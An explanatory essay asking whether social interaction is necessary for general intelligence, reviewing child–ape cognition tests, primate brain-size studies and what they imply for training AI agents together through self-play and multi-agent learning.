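# Is social interaction necessary for general intelligence, and what does the answer mean for training AI agents together?

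## What it would mean for social interaction to be necessary

Human beings solve a wider range of problems than any other animal, and they depend on one another unusually heavily. Children learn language, tool use and arithmetic from other people, and their ancestors spent millions of years in groups whose members both helped and outwitted each other. Some AI researchers reason that if human intelligence evolved and still develops among other people, then artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, may also need other agents around it. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether animal or program.

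Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes on AI safety, argues in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* that training many agents together is one of the likelier ways to arrive at AGI. He reasons from human evolution, in which competition supplied challenges that were always at about the right difficulty, cooperation made language useful, and the sharing of ideas let knowledge accumulate. Ngo offers this as a claim worth investigating and adds that he does not believe all eight of his claims as stated. A DeepMind team's account of its own research, *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), makes a stronger claim, that people gained their ability to cooperate and solve complex problems "only through (social) interactions", whether by natural selection or by learning. Ngo's claim does not imply that social interaction is necessary, since it could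 be an excellent route to intelligence even if another good route exists without it.

### General intelligence and skill with other minds

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists came to the idea through test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for around 40 per cent of the variation in scores. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) looks for general intelligence in animals. It looks for flexible use of knowledge in new situations, rather than specialised abilities such as a bird's superb memory for where it hid its food, which doesn't help it with anything else.

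Social intelligence is narrower than general intelligence. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, define it for artificial agents as the ability to perform well among other agents, and contrast it with the ability to escape from a maze or predict the next number in a series. Animals that do well on social tasks do not always do as well on others. Burkart and colleagues report that hyenas match the larger monkeys and apes on social tasks, but there is no evidence that hyenas have comparable abilities outside social life. Marmosets and their close relatives beat capuchin and squirrel monkeys on social tasks but lose to them on physical ones. So evidence that living in groups produces social skill is not by itself evidence that it produces general intelligence.

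A definition of intelligence can also make social interaction necessary by accident. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for testing machines, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which places each machine in simulated environments alongside agents that did well in previous rounds of the same test. The proposal is based on the view that intelligence is the product of evolution among other living beings, so it defines intelligence as performance among agents of similar intelligence. Someone who only proved theorems alone could not score on this test, because the definition already includes social interaction. The question of whether social interaction is necessary is only interesting if the test of general intelligence includes many problems that involve no other agents.

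### Four senses of "necessary"

People in this debate slide between at least four claims.

Other agents are *needed in evolution* for an ability if the ability could not have arisen without selection pressure from them. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, gives the example of cheetahs and their prey, each of which became faster because the other did. A gazelle born in a zoo can still run even if it never meets a cheetah.

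Contact with others is *needed in upbringing* if an individual cannot develop the ability without it. No child learns a first language alone, for example. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) summarises the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory that many higher mental functions begin between people and are later internalised by the individual. Children first count aloud with someone guiding them, and later count silently without needing anyone else.

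Other people's knowledge is *needed as inheritance* if an individual depends on what others have found out, whether or not it ever interacts with them. A person alone on an island with a good library has this inheritance and could learn calculus without interacting with anyone there, although someone once taught that person to read. Hardly any human learns only from books and never has company, but that is a reasonable first description of a machine that learns from text.

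Finally, an exchange of views is *needed while thinking* if the ability exists only while several agents, real or simulated, are having that exchange. For example, someone might see the flaw in a plan only when a friend argues against it, or only when they imagine what the friend would say.

Human children get other people's attention and the discoveries of earlier generations at the same time, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) write in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* that a child outside any human culture "would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills". That seems very likely, but such a child would lack both the attention and the discoveries, and the prediction does not separate the effects of the two losses. A survey of AI research, *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), defines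 social learning to include learning from other individuals' "products", so reading alone in a library would count. A narrower usage excludes books and limits social learning to learning by watching others, being taught by them or staying near them, as opposed to learning individually by trial and error.

The distinctions matter in practice because each sense would give an AI developer different work to do.

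| Sense | What it would ask of a developer | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in evolution | Put other agents into the process that shapes the system | A general intelligence that arose without pressure from other agents |
| Needed in upbringing | Give each system teachers or companions while it learns | One that developed without contact with anyone |
| Needed as inheritance | Supply human writing, or some other record of what people know | One that worked everything out from scratch |
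| Needed while thinking | Run several agents together, or have one agent simulate several | One that does as well with no exchange of views, real or simulated |

### Counterexamples and correlations

If social interaction is necessary for general intelligence, then general intelligence is impossible without it. One clear counterexample would refute this claim. Supporting cases cannot prove it, however many there are, because there could still be an undiscovered route to general intelligence without social interaction.

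A correlation is weaker again. It shows at most that interaction helps. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), groups of language models set up to be curious about one another's ideas outperformed single models on seven of eight tasks. That is decent evidence that company helps language models. It would be evidence of necessity only if the single models could not do the tasks at all. A null result doesn't refute necessity either. The experiments in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) put learning agents into a survival game beside an expert that already knew how to play, and they did no significantly better than agents training alone. The researchers conclude that current algorithms are poor at learning from an expert, which is a fact about the algorithms. (The agents did gain something from using tools that others had made.)

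Correlations across species also leave the direction of causation open. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, built a model in which larger brains store more useful knowledge, and that knowledge lets more individuals live off the same land. Brain size and group size then rise together, even if none of the knowledge concerns dealing with the group. In the simulations of *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, learning from others takes hold only once the others know enough to be worth learning from, so some individual intelligence may have to come before social learning.

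Whether an animal is a clear counterexample also depends on how much intelligence the claim is about and what counts as "other agents". General intelligence comes in degrees, so a solitary animal that solves a few new problems refutes the claim that any general intelligence requires social interaction, but not the claim that human-level intelligence does. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues count arms races like the one between cheetahs and gazelles among the social processes that drive innovation. If interaction between predators and prey counts as social, almost every animal evolved socially and almost no animal could be a counterexample. Biological evidence could then hardly refute the claim, but the claim would no longer be about what most people mean by social life.

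### Rival accounts of why some brains grew large

The adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, according to the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar in *The Social Brain Hypothesis* (1998). Large brains must have had some benefit that outweighed this energy use, and biologists disagree about what it was.

According to the social brain hypothesis, large primate brains evolved mainly to handle the demands of group life, such as keeping track of relationships, forming coalitions and deceiving rivals. Its main support is a correlation across primate species between group size and the relative size of the neocortex, the part of the brain associated with reasoning. In *The social brain hypothesis*, Dunbar (2024) still defends this view and argues that interpretations of contrary findings confuse what limits brain size, such as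 diet, with what large brains are for.

According to the ecological explanation, large brains evolved mainly to find and process food and to survive in demanding habitats. Fruit is more scattered than leaves and doesn't last as long, so fruit-eaters have more to remember, and extracting termites or nuts takes some skill. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* extends the idea beyond primates to octopuses and their relatives.

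The cultural intelligence hypothesis is the claim that learning from others makes a species, or its members, more intelligent. It has two versions. In the human version, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and their co-workers propose that young children have special skills for communicating, learning from others and reading intentions, which let them absorb what their group already knows. Most of the gap between adult humans and apes would then come from that early start rather than from a better all-purpose brain.

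The version for all species comes from Carel van Schaik and his co-workers. As Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) state it in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, selection for learning from others also improves individual learning, so species with richer opportunities to learn socially should become more intelligent over time. Burkart and colleagues argue that general-purpose brain tissue is worth maintaining only when an animal turns it into useful skills, which happens much more reliably when the animal has others to learn from.

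Both versions have critics. In *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017), the primatologist Andrew Whiten raises the paradox that an animal able to copy a solution has less reason to think one up. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017), Dunbar and Susanne Shultz grant that information can spread only within a group, but doubt that animals would accept the serious disadvantages of group living just to exchange it.

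Most of these claims are about what happened in particular lineages, which is weaker than claiming that it had to happen. Even if the social brain hypothesis fully explained how primates evolved large brains, we still wouldn't know whether foraging could have produced large brains in some other animal. The hypothesis also concerns brain size, and Herrmann and colleagues point out that correlations with brain size don't show which skills the extra tissue brought.

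### How machines learn, alone and together

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Training begins with a huge, fixed collection of writing, most of it by people. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next one slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, many facts and a good deal of reasoning. It doesn't interact with anyone during this stage. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning.

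In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a new observation and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to repeat actions that earn reward. A program in a maze might get 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. This fails if the program never happens to reach the exit, because every attempt then scores 0 and it has nothing to learn from.

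One way around this is self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain the advantage by imagining a beginner who trains only against a grandmaster, never wins, and so never receives a reward. Against another beginner, the same player would win about half the time, and the two would improve together.

Multi-agent training is the wider category, covering any training in which an agent's experience and reward depend on other agents that also act and often learn. Because each agent's progress changes the problem for the others, the agents can create an autocurriculum, a sequence of new challenges that no designer set. Self-play belongs in this category. A program that mastered a game by playing itself, without a teacher, still had an opponent, so it is not a clean example of intelligence without other agents.

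Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues build their case for a "social path" on these methods, using an argument about data as well as an analogy with evolution. Learning systems improve with more and richer data, but they eventually exhaust what they can learn from a fixed dataset. For example, the researchers say that no algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics, could have predicted its result. A lone reinforcement learner makes its own data, but in a small, unchanging world it settles into a routine and stops seeing anything new. Other agents keep changing the world, which gives the learner new data. The researchers concede that, as of 2024, multi-agent systems still failed to produce innovations that keep building on one another.

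The step about other agents needs the most scrutiny. The double-slit example shows that a learner needs experiments, but a physicist working alone could have run that one with a light source and a screen. Other agents are one of several sources of new data, and the argument holds only if nothing else can replace them.

### When evidence about animals bears on machines

Evolution worked under restrictions that engineers do not share. Natural selection cannot copy what one brain has learned into another, so an animal's knowledge dies with it unless another animal watched or was taught. Engineers can copy a trained system as often as they like. They can also choose the tasks it is trained on, whereas natural selection only favours whatever leaves more descendants. Humans developed language only because it served that end, but, as Ngo notes in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, developers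 trained the language model GPT-3 on language directly.

A finding about animals supports training AI agents together only if social life did something for the animals that AI training also needs, and engineers have no easier way to do it. Passing on knowledge is the weakest case for the analogy, since copying files and training on text both do it without any interaction. Helping animals get enough food to support a large brain also barely carries over, because a developer's budget doesn't depend on whether the system finds food. Supplying new problems of the right difficulty is the strongest case. Engineers can write problems, but they have to think of them first, and someone has to decide which direction the learner should explore. Rivals that improve at the same rate as the learner do part of that work.

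Evidence from animals that social interaction is unnecessary carries over to machines better than evidence that it is necessary. Even if every highly intelligent species turned out to be social, engineers might still manage without social interaction, because they can copy knowledge and set tasks, which evolution could not. But if a solitary species became highly intelligent, then evolution managed without social interaction despite lacking those tools, and it is hard to see why engineers could not do the same. This evidence still carries over imperfectly, because a solitary animal has a body, a world full of things to try and hundreds of millions of years of selection behind it, and a program that trains alone may lack a substitute for any of these.

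## Children, chimpanzees and orangutans on the same tests

In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues tested their human version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis. They gave children, chimpanzees and orangutans the same large set of problems, some about objects and some about other individuals, and compared the scores.

Herrmann and colleagues hypothesize that primates in general evolved skills for competing and cooperating with others in their group, and that humans evolved additional skills for learning from their group. Every human group has its own tools, symbols and customs, which children can acquire only from people who already have them, by working beside experts or, in many societies, by going to school. The researchers call children's early social skills a "bootstrap" because they let children acquire the knowledge from which adult abilities with numbers, machines and much else develop.

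A human brain is about three times the size of an ape's, so a simpler rival explanation is that it may just do everything better, with more memory, faster learning and longer-range planning. The researchers call this the general intelligence hypothesis. The name is slightly misleading, since both sides agree that human adults have general intelligence and disagree only about how they acquire it.

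If humans have a better all-purpose brain, very young children should lead apes by about the same margin on every kind of problem. If humans instead have special skills for learning from others, then at some age before school, children should be no better than apes at problems involving objects but already well ahead at problems involving people.

### The tests and the scores

The team built the Primate Cognition Test Battery for this purpose. Ten of its 16 tasks are physical, covering space, quantities and causality. In one, the experimenter hides a reward under one of three cups and then swaps the cups. In another, she shakes two cups, and only the one with food rattles. The other six tasks are social, covering social learning, communication and theory of mind (understanding what others see, want or intend). In these, the experimenter might point at the cup that holds the reward, or try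 and fail to open it, before the participant chooses.

The participants were 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children who were two and a half years old, give or take two months. The children had been talking for about a year. A human experimenter tested each participant alone for three to five hours in total, spread over several days.

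| Proportion correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical domain** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Tool use (one task) | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| **Social domain** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high as either ape on the social ones. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicted this pattern, and Herrmann and colleagues concluded that their results strongly supported it and did not support the rival hypothesis.

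The contrast is less clear in the individual tasks. Social learning had three trials, in which the experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a plastic tube. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), who later gave the same tasks to monkeys in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, explain that participants scored only if they opened the tube the way the experimenter had, even if they got the food out by another method. The social score is the average of three scales, so these three trials make up a third of it, and they account for about 0.25 of the children's 0.39 lead over chimpanzees. Without them the lead would be about 0.20, which is still substantial, but children did not lead on every task. In one, an experimenter put a reward in one of two cups and left, and the participant had to show a second experimenter which cup it was in. Children scored 0.72,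 chimpanzees 0.74 and orangutans 0.73.

The tie on physical tasks is also largely due to the tool-use task, a single trial in which the participant had to rake in a reward with a stick. About three-quarters of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with a quarter of the children. The children did better on the other three causality tasks, averaging 0.80 to the chimpanzees' 0.63. Without the tool-use task, the children lead by about 0.05 on the physical domain as a whole.

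So four of the battery's 113 trials account for much of the gap between the children's physical and social leads. With those trials included, the children have no lead on physical tasks and a lead of 0.39 on social ones. Without them, the leads are roughly 0.05 and 0.20. There is no good reason to exclude the trials, since raking in food and copying a method are both real skills. The children's lead is larger on social tasks either way, but "equal with objects, far ahead with people" is a less robust summary than the overall scores suggest.

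Guessing also makes the physical and social results harder to compare. A participant could succeed by luck on nine-tenths of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. Someone who guesses which of two cups rattled will be right half the time, so the chimpanzees' score of 0.61 on that task was not far above chance, and the children's lead, at 0.85, was larger than it looks. Guessing doesn't help with a social task such as opening a tube exactly as demonstrated. The scoring therefore shrinks differences on physical tasks more than on social ones, which may explain some of the contrast between the domains.

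### Unseen causes

Herrmann and colleagues offer another possible explanation for their results, which is that humans may be better than apes at reasoning about unseen causes of every kind, including other people's intentions. In two of the causality tasks on which children led, hidden food made a cup rattle or made a bump under a cloth. Intentions are also hidden, and they cause behaviour.

The researchers think it plausible that this ability to infer hidden causes first evolved for understanding other people and only later spread to objects. But the scores are no more evidence for that order than for the reverse. Inferring hidden causes would also have helped someone track an animal from its footprints. If the ability evolved for tasks like that, the children's advantage on social tasks would be a by-product of something that had little to do with social life.

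The scores also hint at a more general factor. Children had more self-control than chimpanzees, who had more than orangutans. Within each species, individuals with more self-control did better on the physical tasks, though not on the social ones. Self-control is useful for many kinds of problem, so this slightly favours the rival hypothesis.

### Human testers

The best-known objection came a few months later in a letter by de Waal, Boesch, Horner and Whiten (2008), *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*. Humans had tested both groups, so only the apes faced a tester of another species. The letter argued that this may matter little in problems about cups and sticks, but that social tasks depend on the relationship between tester and subject, so the method would handicap apes in the domain where they did badly. It also objected that the children could follow spoken instructions and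 had a parent beside them who might have given unconscious cues. It cited considerable evidence that apes learn from other apes, including experiments in which new techniques spread through whole groups.

In the reply printed with the letter, the original team argued that most of these complaints apply to physical and social tasks alike, so they can't explain why only the social scores differed. This argument is a little hasty, since a parent's glance or a spoken hint could help more with some tasks than with others. The remaining complaint was that the apes, unlike the children, were tested by a member of another species. Where it could, the team had chosen social tasks on which earlier studies had found no substantial difference between human and ape partners. It had also measured how readily each participant approached strangers and new objects, and the children were shyer than the apes.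 Only one study had directly compared a human demonstrator with an ape one, and it found no difference.

In its reply, the team also narrowed its claim about social learning. It called apes "skilled social learners" and said that children copy a demonstrator's exact method more often, while apes often prefer to solve the problem in their own way. This changes what the most lopsided scores in the table mean. If a chimpanzee ignores the demonstration and still gets the food, that isn't evidence that it lacks intelligence, and is arguably evidence of intelligence. Exact copying still matters because it lets a child learn a technique without understanding why it works, which is how a group can keep methods that none of its members could have invented alone.

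Later experiments have mostly gone against the critics on this point. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026) reviews tests in which apes still did not copy actions when the demonstrators were trained apes. Children still copied when they had to watch from behind bars. Tennie co-authored several of these experiments, but Kalan comes from the opposing camp of researchers who study wild apes, and the two agree that the question is still open. They also note that people have trained captive apes to imitate, so apes can learn at least some of this skill.

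### Different childhoods

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) lists nine studies that reported a human advantage in social understanding, including the 2007 one, and argues that none of them isolates the effect of species. The apes lived in institutions, while the children lived with families. The researchers took whatever captive apes were available, but recruited children mainly through advertisements. Testing conditions also differed, and the 2007 study compared children aged two and a half with apes aged 3 to 21. Most importantly, the German toddlers had spent two and a half years among people who point at things, look at them and hand them over, and the social tasks largely involve these same actions. Leavens and colleagues compare this with early American intelligence tests, on which recent immigrants scored badly because they did not know the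 language or customs, but psychologists attributed their scores to heredity.

Leavens and colleagues' criticism that only the apes had a barrier between them and the experimenter doesn't apply to most of the 2007 tasks, in which the children also sat behind a plastic window. The difference in upbringing is harder to dismiss. In an earlier experiment, children did better than a group of apes at following a pointing finger to find food. Leavens looked separately at the two apes in that group whom people had raised in a human setting, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, and found that they did about as well as the children. Two animals are a very small sample, but according to Leavens and colleagues, every ape brought up in unusually close contact with humans has learned to point.

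Tomasello and Call (2008), two members of the 2007 team, say in reply to an earlier critique by Boesch that captive apes show no sign of having fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and that apes raised by humans seem to have more. They were defending research on captive animals, but if a human upbringing improves an ape's scores, upbringing probably also explains some of the gap between children and sanctuary apes. It can't explain the whole gap, because apes raised in human homes have never learned to talk, though they heard as much speech as a child does. Leavens and colleagues accept that as a real difference between the species.

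Another worry is that early trauma had harmed the apes' social skills, since many sanctuary apes are orphans. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* compares 14 orphans with 14 apes raised by their mothers. The two groups did equally well on social tasks, and the orphans did somewhat worse on physical ones. A sample this small could miss a modest effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that losing a mother explains the apes' low social scores. The orphans had human carers, so they had not grown up without company.

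### Matching the ages

In a follow-up, *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, Wobber and colleagues (2014) dealt with the problem of age by comparing 48 children aged about two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. They used 14 tasks, many of them from the original battery. At two, children and apes were about level on physical tasks. By four, the children had moved ahead, while the apes still performed as they had at two. On social tasks, the children were ahead from the start, and their lead grew. The researchers also followed 44 young apes for three years, and the results supported these findings.

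This supports the bootstrap better than the 2007 study could, because children's social advantage appears first and their physical advantage follows, as we would expect if they use their social skills to acquire the physical ones. It also means that the tie on the physical tests at two and a half comes shortly before children pull ahead.

Children's earlier lead on social tasks may not have caused their later lead on physical ones. Human brains take a long time to mature, and a better all-purpose brain might improve performance on social tasks by age two and on physical tasks only by four. By four, children have also had two more years of conversation, toys and attentive adults. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether children who learn more from others at two go on to do better with objects at four. Neither this study nor the original one was designed to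 measure that.

### Monkeys, parrots and the search for a general factor

Other researchers have since given the battery to other animals, and the results raise doubts about what a tie on it means. Schmitt and colleagues tested 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons, monkeys whose ancestors split from those of the apes more than 20 million years ago and whose brains are relatively smaller. The monkeys did about as well as the apes on quantities, communication and social learning, though almost none of the animals scored on social learning. Chimpanzees beat both kinds of monkey on causality, mainly because no monkey used the stick, and they beat the macaques on space. The macaques scored higher than the chimpanzees on theory of mind (0.59 to 0.40). Schmitt and colleagues warn against reading much into the theory of mind result, since a monkey can follow someone's gaze by reflex and can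 pick the right cup because the experimenter's hand is near it.

They took their results to mean that social intelligence evolved unusually fast in the human line, since monkeys and apes scored about the same and only children stood out. They also suggest that the physical tasks may be so easy that most primates do well on them, and the social tasks, which come largely from research on human children, so hard for other animals that most of them do badly. Such tests would make monkeys and apes look alike even if their abilities differed. This would also weaken the central result of 2007, because a test that barely separates baboons from chimpanzees might also fail to separate chimpanzees from children.

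*Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a study that supports the same conclusion. Its 37 parrots, from four species, matched chimpanzees on the social tasks and did worse on the physical ones. The parrots often performed no better than chance, although the same species had done better in other experiments. If parrots that were mostly guessing could match the chimpanzees' social score, that score is probably close to the bottom of the scale.

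Besides comparing average scores, researchers can look for general intelligence by checking whether individuals who do well on one task also do well on the others, which is how psychologists arrived at *g* in humans. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* applies this method to the 106 chimpanzees and 105 children, using 15 tasks. In both species, scores on the spatial tasks were correlated. The chimpanzees' remaining scores fitted a single further factor, but the children's needed two, one for physical problems and one for social ones. The analysis therefore did not find a single general ability in either species, and it found a separate social ability only in the children, which is consistent with the idea that humans have a specialised ability for dealing with people.

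Analyses of this kind need reliable scores, and a task with only one or three trials can't provide them for an individual. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that a weak correlation between two tasks may mean that they draw on different abilities, or only that the measurements were imprecise. A later project addressed this by testing the same animals many times. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* reports on 48 apes of four species, each of which took six tasks in ten sessions over a year and a half. Apes that did well on one non-social task tended to do well on others, which looks like at least a modest form of general intelligence. Their scores on social tasks were unrelated to their non-social scores or to one another.

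This counts against the idea that social skill and general intelligence are the same thing. An ape's skill with other individuals does little to predict how well it will solve other problems, and such a correlation would have been the simplest sign of a connection. Social life could still have driven the evolution of general intelligence in apes, since abilities with a shared history can vary independently today.

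### Why the comparison cannot show necessity

The 2007 study tested children of two and a half because school had not yet influenced them, but their families had talked to them and played with them all their lives. The study therefore compares human genes plus a human upbringing with ape genes plus a sanctuary upbringing, and its results can't show how much genes and upbringing each contribute.

Even the children's early social skills may be partly a result of upbringing. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a recent hypothesis by Kliesch that traces these skills to the first year of life. A young chimpanzee can soon move about and explore by itself, but a human baby is alert long before it can crawl. It therefore spends months watching its carers and gets into the habit of learning about the world through them. If the hypothesis is right, babies inherit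 their helplessness and curiosity, but much of what else produces these skills comes from their carers. Tests on children aged two and a half come too late to check this.

A larger obstacle is that nobody in the study had grown up alone. The chimpanzees and orangutans lived in sanctuaries with human carers. To show that contact with others is needed in upbringing, a study would have to compare individuals raised with it to individuals raised without it. This study therefore did not test the team's prediction about a child outside any human culture, and the evidence on children and monkeys raised with little contact comes from other research.

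Chimpanzees tracked hidden objects, compared quantities and used a stick about as well as the children did or better, without language or anything like the teaching a child gets. That amount of flexible problem-solving therefore doesn't require human social learning. It may still require a chimpanzee's kind of social life, either now or in its ancestors. That possibility falls under van Schaik's version of the hypothesis, which covers all species.

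The study also doesn't show that other minds are needed for general intelligence to evolve. It can suggest that humans evolved special social skills, but not why those skills were an advantage. Herrmann and colleagues say that nobody knows the conditions in which the skills evolved, and offer cooperative hunting or gathering as one possibility. If that is right, even the most social human abilities evolved partly because they helped people get food.

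If the cultural intelligence hypothesis is entirely correct, children need their social skills because they can get their group's knowledge only through other people. The hypothesis explains why this knowledge matters so much to human intelligence, so it strongly supports the view that intelligence requires knowledge inherited from others. But comparing children and apes can't show whether a different kind of learner could get the same knowledge without social interaction, because neither children nor apes can get it any other way.

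## Group size, diet and brain size in primates

Biologists compare many species to find habits that go with large brains, because tests on living apes and children can't show why primates evolved them. The idea that group living is the important habit predates these comparisons. In 1966 the primatologist Alison Jolly pointed out that lemurs live in groups much like those of monkeys but are far less clever with objects. She inferred that social life came first and that primate intelligence developed within it. Ten years later the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that apes show more intelligence in the laboratory than they need for finding food, and that their hardest problems come from dealing with one another. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, trace most later research to Humphrey's essay.

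Dunbar tested the idea in 1992 using the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Across 38 primate genera (sets of closely related species), the ratio rose with average group size but not with the share of fruit in the diet.

On this account, group size should matter because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of animals. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs and a group of 40 contains 780. An animal that needs to know who will side with whom in a fight has to keep track of pairs as well as individuals.

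### Why species are not independent data points

Suppose ten species of monkey have large brains and live in large groups, while ten others have small brains and live in small groups. If each set inherited both traits from a single ancestor, the traits may have changed together only once, so the twenty species would not be twenty independent pieces of evidence that group size and brain size are linked. Any other difference between those two ancestors, such as diet, would explain the difference in brain size equally well.

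A phylogenetic regression corrects for this with the help of the species' family tree. It starts from an ordinary equation such as

log(brain) = a + b × log(body) + c × log(group size) + d × (1 if the species eats leaves, otherwise 0) + error

The equation includes body size because bigger animals have bigger brains regardless of their behavior. The error is the difference between a species' actual brain size and the size the rest of the equation predicts. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors of different species are unrelated, whereas phylogenetic regression assumes that close relatives have similar errors. For two species *i* and *j*, it sets the covariance of their errors to σ² × λ × *t*, where σ² is the rate at which errors build up over time, λ is a number between 0 and 1 estimated from the data, and *t* is how long the two species shared an ancestral line before they split.

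If λ is 0, the analysis treats species as independent. If λ is 1, relatives are as similar as they would be if brain size had drifted randomly along the branches of the evolutionary tree. Chimpanzees and bonobos, which share nearly all their evolutionary history, then count for little more than one species.

### Larger samples, weaker social effects

Alex DeCasien, then a doctoral student in anthropology, came to the question because two studies had conflicting results. In her account, *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, she describes one study that found the largest brains in monogamous primates and another that found them in species where both sexes have several mates. Both claimed to support the social brain hypothesis. If either result would support it, the hypothesis doesn't predict much about which mating system goes with larger brains.

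DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies. After they allowed for body size and shared ancestry, diet predicted brain size, but group size and mating system did not. Fruit-eaters had about 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf-eaters, according to WGBH's *What gave some primates bigger brains* (2017). The researchers left out humans because our unusually large brains would distort the comparison.

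Howler monkeys and spider monkeys, both from South America, illustrate the result. Both live in rainforest in groups of about ten, but howlers eat mostly leaves and spider monkeys look for ripe fruit. In 1981 the anthropologist Katharine Milton calculated that spider monkeys have to search an area more than 25 times as large as howlers do. Spider monkeys' brains are also over twice the size of howlers', as Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big* reports. But their social lives differ more than their similar group sizes suggest. Spider monkeys split into small parties to forage and meet up again later, and Ashton and colleagues cite evidence that primates with this arrangement show more self-control than those in stable groups. Keeping track of companions who are out of sight may also take some brainpower.

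Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, found that the answer depended on whose field data they used. Body size alone explained 77 per cent of the variation in brain size in one dataset and 73 per cent in the other. When they added group size, diet, home range (the area a group uses), whether the species is active by day, and whether it lives on the ground, the figures rose only to 80 and 75 per cent. The dispute between social and ecological explanations is therefore about a small part of the variation.

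Home range appeared in all seven of the best-fitting models, and group size in two. But when the researchers limited both datasets to the same species and used the same brain measurements, diet was the significant predictor in one and home range in the other. This inconsistency is partly due to the field data, because a regression uses one average per species while estimates of baboon group size differ about twentyfold between populations.

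Group size did predict brain size when Powell and colleagues analysed only the species that the anatomist Heinz Stephan and his co-workers had measured by 1981. Most of the research supporting the social brain hypothesis relies on those measurements, so the original correlation may depend substantially on which primate brains the anatomists happened to have.

### Brains that lag behind habits

Standard phylogenetic regression assumes that brains adapt instantly. But a monkey whose ancestors recently switched from fruit to leaves may still have a fruit-eater's brain. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues modelled this delay in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022). In their model, each combination of diet and social life has an optimal brain size θ, and brain size *y* moves towards it at an expected rate of −α(*y* − θ). Brain size is therefore expected to change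 faster the further it is from the optimum, and to cover half the distance in a time of ln 2/α.

Across 128 primate species, diet and mating system were both linked to brain size. Together with group size, they explained about a third of the variation left over after accounting for body size. In some primates, a male's range overlaps those of several separate females, while in others, several males and females live and mate together. A change from the first system to the second would roughly triple brain size over the 73 million years of the family tree in a species that doesn't eat leaves. Switching to leaves would then reduce brain size by almost half, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. Species in larger groups had very slightly smaller brains, but this effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives.

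This is the best evidence from the large samples that social life matters, but it fits the original hypothesis poorly, because Dunbar built that hypothesis on group size. The effect sizes are also extrapolations, because the researchers' best estimate of the time a primate brain takes to evolve halfway to its optimum size is longer than primates have existed, and that estimate is extremely uncertain. The results of *Why big brains?* are similarly mixed, with diet in all of its best models for primates and some support for two measures of sociality.

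### Whether fruit pays for large brains or selects for them

Dunbar told Smithsonian Magazine that the 2017 diet study had a "serious flaw" because it treated diet, which limits brain size, and social life, which drives it, as rival explanations. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* sets out the distinction in detail. A species needs rich food to sustain a large brain, but rich food doesn't explain why it would evolve one. Leaf-eaters struggle to feed a large brain because they have to stop eating when their stomachs are full and wait for bacteria to break down the leaves.

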